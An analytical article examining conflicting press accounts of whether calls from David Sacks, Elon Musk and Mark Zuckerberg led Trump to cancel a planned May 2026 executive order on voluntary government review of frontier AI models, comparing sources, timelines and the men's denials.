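# The Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks calls and Trump's cancelled AI order of May 2026

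## The order, the planned signing and the three men

On the afternoon of 21 May 2026, US President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in the Oval Office. About three hours before the ceremony, with some guests already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. Press reports attributed the cancellation to conversations between Trump and three men from the technology industry, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, say that the Musk and Zuckerberg calls came after Trump had made his decision.

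An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The May 2026 order dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the text that Trump was expected to sign (the May draft). Most of it told agencies to protect the government's own networks against AI-aided hacking. The part that drew attention would have set up a voluntary review. A company could ask the government whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model", which agencies would judge by a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The company could then give the government access up to 90 days before public release, so that there was time to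 find and patch software flaws the model might expose. Trump signed a narrower version, with a window of up to 30 days, on 2 June.

### From Mythos to a draft order

Little in Trump's record pointed towards an order of this kind. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) recounts that his administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that building would win the future, not "hand-wringing about safety". This was before the arrival of a model that was unusually good at hacking.

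Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws into an attack that gave complete control of the machine. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers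 had a comparable tool. That head start looked short, because by early May Axios was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities.

The first alarm in Washington concerned the banks. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system as a whole and was unrelated to the administration's separate quarrel with Anthropic. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, trace the push for government vetting partly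 to growing concern within the banking industry, though at this meeting the officials were warning the bankers. According to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, Bessent was thinking about payment systems as well as Mythos, and he came to describe himself as "one of the point people on our AI policy".

Bessent found an ally in Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI policy day to day. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes her as receptive to his concerns about the financial sector. On 17 April they met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treated the meeting as a possible thaw in the administration's relations with the company. According to Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), Anthropic had balked at letting the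 Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal attacks and mass surveillance, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred its model from defence contracts. By April Anthropic was fighting that designation in court.

At the end of April the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office led by Sean Cairncross, began working with the big AI companies on what became the order. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, has the most detail on this stage. Cairncross's staff met OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, separately and together, and heard their comments on the wording and what they would not accept. The office's lawyers asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. One source said that the text never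 went through the inter-agency process, in which departments usually comment on a proposal before it reaches the president. If that is right, some AI companies knew more about the order as it was being drafted than parts of the government did.

*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent said in private that all this was going too slowly, and that Treasury and the cyber director's office had clashed over jurisdiction. Two senior officials who spoke to Politico placed Bessent and Wiles in a middle camp that wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, and Sacks wanted a lighter touch than either group.

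### Hassett and the FDA

The public heard several versions of the plan in the first week of May. The Hill's *White House scrambles to tame AI fears* (2026) gives the sequence. The New York Times reported that the White House was considering vetting AI models before their release. A day later, Politico reported a proposal to make companies get the government's approval. On Wednesday 6 May, Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be released once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Hassett directs the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House office that coordinates economic policy.

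The comparison to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a strong one. The FDA has to approve a new medicine before a company may sell it in the United States, and the testing takes years. AI companies release new models every few months. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, told Politico that an approval which officials could withhold would be "a huge issue for any company". He worried partly that if one company got its approval and a rival had to wait, even a few weeks could matter. The Hill described the industry's mood as panic.

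The White House began to back away the same day. On Wednesday night Wiles wrote on X that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". It was the fourth post on an official account she had opened the week before. On Thursday a senior White House official told Politico that Hassett's remarks were "taken out of context a little bit", and that the people inside who were intent on regulation were a minority. Neither explained what the order would contain.

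Two weeks later the May draft turned out to be voluntary, and it included a sentence ruling out any reading of it as a licensing requirement. Legally, it was nothing like drug approval, but executives had already heard one of the president's senior economic advisers describe the aim in those terms. Anyone who wanted to warn Trump that the order would amount to licensing in practice could point to the adviser's remarks.

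### Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks

Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX, the carmaker Tesla and xAI, which builds AI models in competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He had held a formal White House role earlier in Trump's term but had left it, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report. In the same week as Hassett's interview, xAI, Google and Microsoft had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate some of their models before release, according to Nusca's *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* (2026). CAISI, a Commerce Department body, tests models by agreement with the companies, and much of what the May draft proposed would have built on such agreements.

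Zuckerberg is the founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops advanced AI models. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Zuckerberg criticized Trump during the first term but became a vocal supporter in the year before the cancelled signing. In March 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel made up mostly of technology executives. Goldman (2026) points out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Musk was not among the appointees.

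Sacks is a venture capitalist who was a partner of Musk's in the early days of the payments company PayPal. He was among Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump chose him in December 2024 as "AI and crypto czar", a new post guiding the administration's policy on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. "Czar" is Washington's informal word for an official who coordinates one subject across the government. Kahn calls him an accelerationist, which in this reporting means someone who wants AI developed fast and with little regulation.

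Sacks left his post as AI and crypto czar eight weeks before the planned signing. On 26 March 2026, Reuters reported, he said in a television interview that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a temporary official limited in his case to 130 days of service. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had not served those days consecutively, so they could last well over a year.

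Sacks kept another position, though. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), published the day before that interview, names him co-chair of PCAST alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Trump had already said in December 2024 that Sacks would lead the council. PCAST brings together volunteer experts from outside the federal government, as Taylor (2026) explains in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. It advises the president but has no power to approve or block an executive order.

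This accounts for the confusing labels in the coverage. On the day of the cancellation, Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called Sacks an "AI adviser" and "a top Trump adviser". Its story on the June signing, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), described him as a former czar and "current adviser" with a position outside the White House. Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) called him the "former AI czar", and Kahn wrote that he was no longer officially Trump's AI adviser. All of these are defensible, because on 21 May Sacks had no job on the White House staff and no authority over the order, but he co-chaired a council that advises the president on technology. The officials who drafted the order also still thought him worth consulting. According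 to *Silicon override*, Kratsios, Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, were among those who briefed him on it that week.

The three men had different ties to Trump. Sacks had recently been an official and still had a formal role on an advisory council and access to the order's drafters. Zuckerberg sat on the same council but also ran a company that the order might affect. Musk had a company at stake too, and judging by the March appointments, his connection to Trump was personal.

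### The invitations

On Tuesday 19 May, Vance told reporters that the administration wanted to encourage innovation while also "protecting people", but declined to discuss the order's specifics. Industry officials started to receive details that night, Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. According to a summary sent to companies, the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, would have the final say on which models counted as covered frontier models.

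Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order's voluntary system, Kahn writes, but others in the industry wanted a much shorter review window. Some of Trump's followers thought the plan too weak. That same week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other loyalists signed an open letter urging the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Their proposal was close to what Hassett had described and his colleagues had disowned. Government officials were still arguing late on Wednesday night about how heavily the order would burden companies.

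On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Zuckerberg's Meta to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Musk's xAI was not on the list.

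## What anonymous sources said about the calls

Almost everything known about who spoke to Trump between Wednesday's invitations and Thursday's cancellation comes from anonymous sources, whose names reporters know but don't publish. The label "senior White House official" narrows down where a source works, but "a person familiar with the matter" could be a cabinet secretary, a company lobbyist or someone who heard the story from either. None of the first accounts describes a source as having listened to a call.

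Politico, Axios, Semafor and the Washington Post each published its own account within days. Politico followed with a longer story on 28 May, which The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* and TechCentral.ie summarised. The accounts agree much more about Sacks than about Musk and Zuckerberg.

| Account | Sources | Who spoke to Trump, and when | Who placed the call | Effect claimed |
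|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 21 May (Cai and colleagues) | A senior White House official and two people familiar with the matter | Sacks, on Thursday morning according to the official, but also "in the days before" | Sacks | Sacks "derailed" the order, though other industry leaders also opposed it |
| Axios, 21 May | "Sources familiar", number not given, and no source cited for the timing | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Not stated | Objections from Sacks and some executives stopped the signing, but one source gave Trump's dislike of regulation as the main reason |
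| Semafor, May | "People familiar with the matter", number not given | No conversation with Trump described | Not stated | Musk, Zuckerberg, Sacks and others persuaded "the White House" |
| Washington Post (*Silicon override*) | Three people for the tech leaders' warnings, one of them for the order of events | Sacks and unnamed industry leaders before the postponement, Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon | Not stated | The calls "helped persuade" Trump not to sign |
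| Politico, 28 May (via The Daily Beast and TechCentral.ie) | Two senior White House officials | Sacks, hours before the signing | Sacks | Sacks talked Trump into a reversal |

### The call from Sacks

The best-supported claim is that Sacks spoke to Trump before the postponement and argued against the order. Cai and colleagues reported this at 9:06 that Thursday evening. A senior White House official told them that Sacks had phoned the president that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it", an account that much of the later coverage repeats. The official and one other person said Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews would slow them down in competition with China.

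If nobody at the White House knew about the call while it was happening, the official must have learned of it afterwards from Trump, Sacks or a colleague. The account could still be right, and Trump would be an excellent source because he was on the call. But in that case "derailed it" is the official's interpretation of a conversation they took no part in.

The Politico story is also slightly inconsistent about when Sacks spoke up. The official described concerns on Wednesday night and a call on Thursday morning, the day of the ceremony. Elsewhere, citing the official and both of the other people, Politico reported that Sacks had raised objections directly with Trump "in the days before" the planned release. The two men may have talked more than once that week, but loose wording is the likelier explanation, since Politico was still updating the story half an hour after publication. The timing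 matters because an earlier conversation would mean that Trump had heard the case against the order and let the invitations go out anyway.

Other outlets support the central claim. One of the Post's sources in *Silicon override* said that Trump decided to postpone after conversations with Sacks and other industry leaders, and a senior administration official told the paper what Sacks had warned him about. Axios placed Sacks's conversation between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which fits the call that Politico's official described. WIRED's sources for *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* said that Trump scrapped the May draft after AI companies and Sacks objected to the 90-day window. The Wall Street Journal headlined its story "David Sacks's 11th-Hour Plea".

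Axios provides the most useful check on these accounts because one of its sources was plainly glad that the order was cancelled. This person called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive term for people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Politico's official sounded dismayed by the cancellation. Both sources described Sacks as an opponent of the order, so one faction is unlikely to have invented his opposition.

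### Whether Sacks had agreed to the order

The officials who drafted the order were so surprised because they thought Sacks had agreed to it. *Silicon override* reports that Sacks told the officials who briefed him that week that he could live with the order, though he pushed for a shorter review window. The Post attributes this to "the person", and by that point in the story it is hard to tell which of its sources that is. Politico's official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks had taken part in a review of the text and that colleagues believed he was "generally happy with it". By 28 May, in an account relayed by The Daily Beast, a senior White House official described Sacks as "just having supported" the group's work before he "thought better of it".

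Saying that Sacks could live with the text is a weaker claim than saying that he supported it. He was asking for a change to the text's most contested provision while officials were counting him as a supporter. Companies wanted the same change. Three people told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had pressed for 14 days instead of 90. The most emphatic description of Sacks's support is also the latest, and it came from someone explaining a week afterwards why the plan had failed.

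By contrast, the source who welcomed the cancellation told Axios that Sacks "hated" the order. If both descriptions are accurate, Sacks either changed his mind within a day or two or was more polite about the order to its drafters than to other people.

By Wednesday night, a day after companies began to see details of the order, Sacks was raising the concern that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory, according to the official who spoke to Politico. He may have changed his mind, having been content with the order after his briefing and then heard from unhappy companies. Politico's description of him as voicing industry concerns suggests this. But the dates would also fit if he had disliked the order all along and took his case to Trump once it was about to be signed. The request for a shorter window proves only that he had at least one reservation before he made the call.

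It is also unclear how much Sacks's objections could have surprised officials. The official who said that nobody knew about Thursday's call also said that Sacks had started raising concerns the night before. *Silicon override* includes drafting officials' point-by-point rebuttals, but does not make clear whether they gave these to Sacks at the time or to reporters later. If they had heard him out on Wednesday night, they were surprised on Thursday that he went straight to the president and that the president agreed with him. In *Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*, a Politico story from 22 May, Burns, Miller and Haslett likewise report that Trump's decision blindsided some senior officials.

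### Musk and Zuckerberg

The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is thinner, and the accounts contradict each other. Axios wrote that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks "all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning", but it cited no source for this and did not say what they discussed. Just above that sentence, Axios cited "sources familiar" for the statement that Trump, Sacks and "some in industry" had discussed the order before the signing. Most readers will conclude from the two statements that Musk and Zuckerberg discussed the order with Trump in time to stop it, which Axios implied but did not state.

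The Post's *Silicon override* cites three people who said that Musk and Zuckerberg were among the tech leaders who spoke with Trump, and that the leaders warned him the vetting system could hold back AI development. The story opens by saying that last-minute calls with industry leaders and Sacks helped persuade Trump not to sign on Thursday. Later in the story, one source gives a sequence of events that considerably weakens that claim. According to this source, Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, then had calls on Thursday afternoon with executives including Musk and Zuckerberg, and afterward told his staff that the order could not move forward.

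Trump had told reporters about the postponement that morning, so a phone call in the afternoon cannot have caused it. The story's opening is still defensible if "not to sign" covers everything Trump decided that day, including what would happen to the text after the ceremony was off. But anyone who read only the first two paragraphs would think Musk and Zuckerberg had stopped the ceremony, and the Post's own chronology does not support that.

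The denials from Musk and Meta agree with the Post's source on the timing but contradict Axios. Both outlets could be right if each man spoke to Trump both before and after the postponement, but neither outlet reported two rounds of calls.

The Post's timing deserves more weight than Axios's. It comes from a source, though only one, and separates the morning from the afternoon. It also weakens the story's most striking claim, so the reporters had no obvious reason to include it unless they believed it. Axios was writing on the day itself, when sources were probably still working out who had talked to whom, and didn't attribute its time window. The Musk and Zuckerberg conversations almost certainly took place, since both sides admit to them, but the evidence that they came before the postponement is weak.

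Semafor's sources said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, among others, persuaded "the White House", and they credited the industry's appeal to sympathetic officials. If companies lobbied staff in the days before the calls, Semafor could be right about the industry's influence even though Musk and Zuckerberg first spoke to Trump on Thursday afternoon.

If Trump spoke to "other industry leaders" before the postponement and to Musk and Zuckerberg only later, as in the Post's chronology, then someone the Post does not name spoke to him early enough that they could have influenced the decision. One of Cai and colleagues' sources also said that Sacks was not the only obstacle and cited opposition from other industry leaders, whom their story does not name either.

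### Who rang whom

Two weeks later, on 4 June, New York Times reporter Tripp Mickle said on the paper's podcast *The Daily* that Trump had called technology executives himself. Mickle named Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not Musk. None of the four outlets' first accounts mentions Andreessen. He may be one of the Post's unnamed industry leaders, but no source makes that connection.

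In Mickle's account, Trump also called the executives on the day of the signing, which suggests that he was asking for advice, or perhaps reassurance, and probably already had doubts, rather than that they were lobbying him to stop the order. The Times and Politico do not contradict each other here, because Politico's official described only the call from Sacks. Sacks could have phoned Trump first, and Trump could then have called others to find out whether they agreed. That sequence would be natural, but nobody has reported it.

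The other early accounts leave open who initiated the calls. Axios wrote that the men "spoke with" Trump, and the body of *Silicon override* refers to phone calls "with" industry leaders. The summary printed above the text in the syndicated copy says the calls were "from" Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks. The French news agency AFP, in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, also described the Post as reporting calls "from" the three men, and wrote that they had "convinced" Trump, where the Post's wording was "helped persuade". The summary and the AFP article both give the callers more initiative than the sources did.

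### Postponing the ceremony and shelving the order

The Post's source described two decisions, one to postpone that day's signing and one to shelve the order, which Trump did by telling his staff that it could not move forward. Most of the coverage treated the two as one. Only the postponement was public. *Silicon override* reports that the White House e-mailed the guests to apologise for the inconvenience and promised "further details about a future date".

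Postponing the signing did not require any change to the order, and Trump could have signed the same text the following week with the same guests. Shelving the order meant that the drafters had to reopen the text or give up on it. If the Post's source is right, the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg came after the decision to postpone and before the decision to shelve. Musk and Zuckerberg would then be right about the timing, and the calls would have been too late to affect the ceremony, but they could still have had considerable influence on what happened to the order afterwards.

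That depends on one person's account, and other officials were less definite about the order's fate. A federal official told the Post that it was not dead and that the White House would probably return to it. A week later, according to The Daily Beast's summary of the Politico story, a senior White House official insisted, "This isn't canceled, it's postponed". The same official thought a clause or two might change, but could also imagine Trump hearing the case again and simply agreeing to go ahead. The Daily Beast's summary also described negotiations as "back to square one".

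Officials may have said some of this to play down a defeat. "Could not move forward" may also have meant "not in this form", which would fit the narrower version that Trump signed in June. Whatever he told his staff on Thursday afternoon did not end the project. The shelving is best understood as a refusal of the May draft, and the evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg contributed to that decision is one source's account that their calls came just before it.

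### How the accounts ran together

Much of the apparent agreement among newspapers on a simpler version of the story, in which three billionaires phoned Trump and stopped the order, comes from outlets repeating one another rather than confirming it independently.

SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) credits Politico with reporting that opponents of the order included Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks. But the Politico story, as it stood at 9:37 on Thursday evening, named only Sacks. AFP also read Politico that way on Friday, since its story in Gulf News distinguishes Politico's account of a call from Sacks from what it calls the Post's "broader account". Unless Politico added the other two names later, SiliconANGLE probably took them from Semafor. SiliconANGLE lists the same three men as Semafor, then adds two more points that Semafor had reported,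 that OpenAI supported the order and that the White House had given the company a green light to pursue regulation in the states.

The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* combines the accounts. It says all three men brought their concerns to Trump between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning, citing the Post and Politico. But that time window comes from Axios, and the Post's own source put two of the three conversations on Thursday afternoon. The Decoder also attributes the "doomers" remark to a government official. Axios attributed it to "one source familiar", while the government official Axios quoted had complained about egos in the technology industry. The difference matters because a government official calling the order unnecessary would be evidence of a split inside the administration.

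Even careful writers sounded more certain than the reporting they relied on. Kahn's article in Fortune (2026), which relied on press accounts for the calls, carries a photo caption stating as fact that Sacks and Zuckerberg "played a key role" in lobbying Trump not to sign. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote more cautiously that Sacks "purportedly" raised the industry's concerns. They quote rival explanations from Politico's official, who blamed the call, and the Axios source, who blamed Trump's dislike of regulation, but the essay's title favours the official's explanation.

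### The sequence of events

No outlet gives an exact time for any of the calls. Trump announced the postponement to reporters that morning, and the Associated Press report containing his remarks, as published by Fortune (2026), is timestamped 2:15 p.m. The sequence below therefore places events by part of the day and gives exact times only for publication.

| When | What happened | Agreed or disputed |
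|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Officials brief Sacks, who indicates that he can live with the order but wants a shorter window | Post and Politico agree that he knew the text. Only unnamed sources describe his assent, and an Axios source said he "hated" the order |
| Tuesday 19 May, night | Industry officials begin to receive details of the order | Agreed |
| Wednesday 20 May | The White House invites company heads to the signing | Agreed |
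| Wednesday night | Officials are still arguing about the burden on companies, and Sacks begins to raise concerns | The argument comes from one official in the Post, Sacks's concerns from one official in Politico |
| Wednesday night to Thursday morning | Musk and Zuckerberg speak with Trump | Disputed: Axios reports it without a named or unnamed source, while Musk, Meta and one Post source put the calls later |
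| Thursday 21 May, morning | Sacks phones Trump | Politico's official gives the time. Post and Axios fit it, but Politico also has "in the days before" |
| Thursday, about three hours before the ceremony | The White House calls off the signing. Trump tells reporters he has postponed it | Agreed |
| Thursday afternoon | Trump has calls with executives, including Musk and Zuckerberg | One Post source, consistent with Musk and Meta on timing, against Axios |
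| Thursday, after those calls | Trump tells staff that the order cannot move forward | One Post source. Other officials described the order as postponed or still alive |
| Thursday, 9:06 p.m. | Politico publishes its account of the call from Sacks | Agreed |

The table has no row for Mickle's account because it is about who placed the calls and which executives took part. The account would change the afternoon entry or add an earlier one, depending on when Trump called Zuckerberg and Andreessen.

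### What the sources had to gain

Officials who worked on the order had a motive to blame Sacks. After weeks of negotiating with companies, they had to explain to the invited executives why there would be no ceremony. By pointing to a secret call from a man who no longer worked in the White House, they could explain the failure without blaming the text, their own preparation or the president. A different explanation might have drawn attention to the turf fight between Treasury and the cyber director's office, which Cai and colleagues reported, or to the inter-agency review that had reportedly never happened. The senior official whom The Daily Beast quotes from the 28 May story was still defending the order a week later, describing it as a request for a first look that didn't tell companies what they could or couldn't do.

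Opponents of the order also had an interest in how the cancellation was explained. The source who told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" attributed the decision to the president's own convictions. That account is more flattering to Trump than the idea that a phone call changed his mind, and it makes the industry's lobbying look less important.

Readers can't simply add up the sources. Politico cited three people for the Sacks account and the Post cited three for the tech leaders' warnings, but these may be six people or the same three. The Post's "senior administration official" and Politico's "senior White House official" described very similar arguments from Sacks about slowing innovation and losing ground to China, and one person could fit both labels. Reporters at competing outlets often call the same officials on the same afternoon. The agreement between Politico's official and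 the Axios source is stronger evidence than the number of sources, because those two were almost certainly different people and wanted different things from the story.

Even a well-placed, honest source can know that a call took place, and perhaps what the caller argued, without knowing how much it mattered to Trump. Politico's official thought the call had derailed the order, while the Axios source thought Trump had never wanted the order. By the June signing, Axios was using more cautious wording that allowed for both explanations, writing that the cancellation "occurred after" Sacks's involvement and that Trump was "also not keen" on the order.

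## What Trump, Musk, Meta and Sacks said on the record

Only Trump can know how much any conversation influenced him. He publicly explained his decision twice within a day, and both times he cited his own objections to the order and did not name anyone who had called him.

### Trump in the Oval Office

Trump first explained why he had postponed the AI order on Thursday 21 May, the day of the planned signing, at an event about federal rules on refrigerants. In the transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026), he told a reporter that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He talked about the jobs AI was creating, then said, "I really thought that could have been a blocker". He said he wanted to make sure it wasn't. When a reporter asked whether he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi Jinping in China the week before, he said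 he had. He then returned to the order without prompting and said he had postponed the signing "because I didn't like what I was seeing".

Trump did not say which aspects he disliked. CBS News, in a story WDEF published as *Trump says he’s postponing AI executive order*, noted that it was unclear which provisions he thought would hold AI back. The Associated Press, in a story PBS published as *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026), wrote that he disliked what he saw in the order's text. That is a reasonable reading, but Trump did not mention the text, and "what I was seeing" could also refer to other people's reactions to the order or the preparations for the ceremony. Neither of the AI questions was about whom he had spoken to, so it means little that he named no callers.

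Trump's point about China matches what Sacks reportedly told him that morning, but he could have made it without Sacks. A few minutes earlier, he had boasted that his administration was removing 43 or 44 regulations for each one it added, and had called regulations "bad for everybody". His answer would make as much sense if he had never liked the order as it would if Sacks had just persuaded him.

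Trump began speaking at 11:47 a.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Commercial Refrigeration Regulations and an Exchange With Reporters* (2026). The AI question comes 32 minutes into Rev's time-stamped transcript, *EPA Annoucement on Refrigerant Regulations*, which puts his answer at about 12:19 p.m., slightly later than the "Thursday morning" in Politico's report. By then, according to CBS, a journalist from Punchbowl, a Washington political newsletter, had already posted news of the delay on X. Since Trump had been in front of reporters for half an hour, he almost certainly made the decision before 11:47.

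He also kept taking questions for at least nine minutes after his answer about AI. The calls that the Washington Post's source dated to Thursday afternoon therefore came after the postponement, even if the source used "afternoon" loosely.

### Trump's interview with Politico

On Friday morning Trump told Politico's Dasha Burns that he had "many" specific concerns about the draft. Asked whether any technology executives had expressed qualms, he replied, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself."

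In this answer Trump acknowledged that others had raised objections with him, which he had not done on Thursday. He did not say who they were or when he heard from them. The question was about executives, but he could easily have been thinking of Sacks. He could just as easily have been thinking of Musk and Zuckerberg, since he had spoken to both by Friday morning, whichever account of the timing is right.

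Trump had an obvious interest in saying, in the second half of his reply, that he had his own doubts, because cancelling the ceremony for that reason looks more decisive than cancelling it because a former adviser phoned. He gained nothing by admitting that he had been "hearing concerns", so that half of the sentence is more informative. He may still have had his own doubts, since someone who already dislikes regulation will easily find his own reasons to agree with a caller who objects to it.

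Trump's explanations before and after the Thursday afternoon calls with Musk and Zuckerberg are modest evidence that the calls did not change his position much. If the calls had turned him against the whole project, he might have sounded more hostile on Friday than on Thursday. He did go from "certain aspects" to "many" concerns, but both times he described something that could be fixed. On Thursday he wanted to make sure the order would not be a blocker, and on Friday he said, "I don't want to approve anything until it's done properly." He may, however, have been blunter with his staff than with reporters.

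### Musk's denial and the Post's amendment

When Axios reported on Thursday that all three men had spoken to Trump by that morning, neither Meta nor Musk's company xAI had responded to its request for comment. After the Post published its story, Musk wrote on X, "This is false," according to an AFP story in The Jakarta Post. He added that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order.

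Musk therefore confirmed that he and Trump had talked, but he did not say who called or what they discussed. "Declining to sign" most naturally refers to Trump's decision about that day's ceremony, so Musk was denying that he had influenced the postponement. He did not address the later decision to shelve the draft.

Musk's claim that he did not know what was in the order is harder to assess, because the Post had named him among the leaders who warned Trump about the vetting system. The press had been describing the plan for weeks, and Axios had published details of the order that week, so Musk could have given such a warning without reading the draft, though he could hardly have argued about individual clauses.

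The White House had not invited xAI to the signing, which makes it more plausible that Musk didn't know what was in the order. But xAI had agreed that month to let the government evaluate its models before release, so he had good reason to take an interest. A draft had also leaked to the press by the time AFP reported his denial, so if he "still" didn't know what was in the order, he had chosen not to find out.

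The Post responded by adding a sentence to *Silicon override*, reporting that Musk, in comments posted after publication, said he had talked with Trump after the decision and "didn't know what was in the order". The sentence directly follows the source's chronology, which agrees with Musk's account of the timing. The amended story carries no correction, omits Meta's denial, and still opens with the claim that calls with industry leaders and Sacks helped persuade Trump not to sign. On Friday, Kahn's article in Fortune also still described calls from Musk and Zuckerberg as part of a successful campaign led by Sacks.

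The amended story marks only Musk's comments as added after publication, so the chronology was probably in the story before he objected. If so, the Post's source placed his call after the decision without having seen his denial, and the two accounts support each other. If the Post added the chronology later, the agreement is weaker evidence, because the source might have been answering a question raised by Musk's post.

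Musk's denial, "This is false," is a fair response to the impression the story's opening gives, but it is too sweeping for the story as a whole. His version of the timing was either already in the story or added alongside his denial.

### Meta's denial

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the event was cancelled. Like Musk, Meta confirmed the conversation and disputed only its timing.

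AFP paraphrased Meta as saying that they spoke after the order was "rescinded". The word is inaccurate, since a president can only rescind an order he has signed. If it meant that Trump had given up on the draft, Meta would also be denying that Zuckerberg influenced that decision. But Stone's statement referred to the event, so it covers only the postponement.

Meta did not claim that Zuckerberg knew nothing about the order. That would have been an odd claim, because the White House had invited him to the signing. The company also did not disclose what he said to Trump. Stone is not known to have taken part in the conversation, so his statement is only as reliable as what Zuckerberg or his staff told him. Still, it is Meta's official answer, and the company would be embarrassed if a White House official produced evidence of an earlier call.

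### What the denials cover

The denials contradict some of the reporting about Musk and Zuckerberg and leave the rest alone.

| Reported claim | Musk | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning (Axios) | Disputes the implication that he spoke to Trump in time to stop the signing | Disputes the same implication |
| Last-minute calls helped persuade Trump not to sign on Thursday (the Post's opening) | Denies it for his own call | Denies it for Zuckerberg's call |
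| Both men spoke to Trump on Thursday afternoon, after the postponement (one Post source) | Agrees that the call came after the decision | Agrees that the call came after the cancellation |
| They warned Trump that the vetting system could hold back AI (three Post sources) | Says he did not know what was in the order | Does not address it |
| After the calls, Trump told staff that the order could not move forward (one Post source) | Does not address it | Does not address it |
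| They and others persuaded the White House, in part by appealing to sympathetic officials (Semafor) | Does not address contact with staff | Does not address contact with staff |

The denials mainly contradict what Axios implied rather than what it stated, because neither gives a time of day. Trump probably made his decision before 11:47 a.m. and could have spoken to both men late that morning, after deciding but before meeting the reporters. Axios's time window and both denials would then be literally true. This probably isn't what happened, because the Post's source put the calls in the afternoon.

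The denials also don't rule out lobbying of officials other than Trump. According to Semafor, Musk and others succeeded because they could appeal to officials who wanted AI developed fast, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk's claim that he didn't know what was in the order makes this account harder to accept in his case, since people who lobby against a document usually find out what it says. Meta's denial doesn't address this kind of lobbying, because its representatives could have spoken to White House staff without Zuckerberg.

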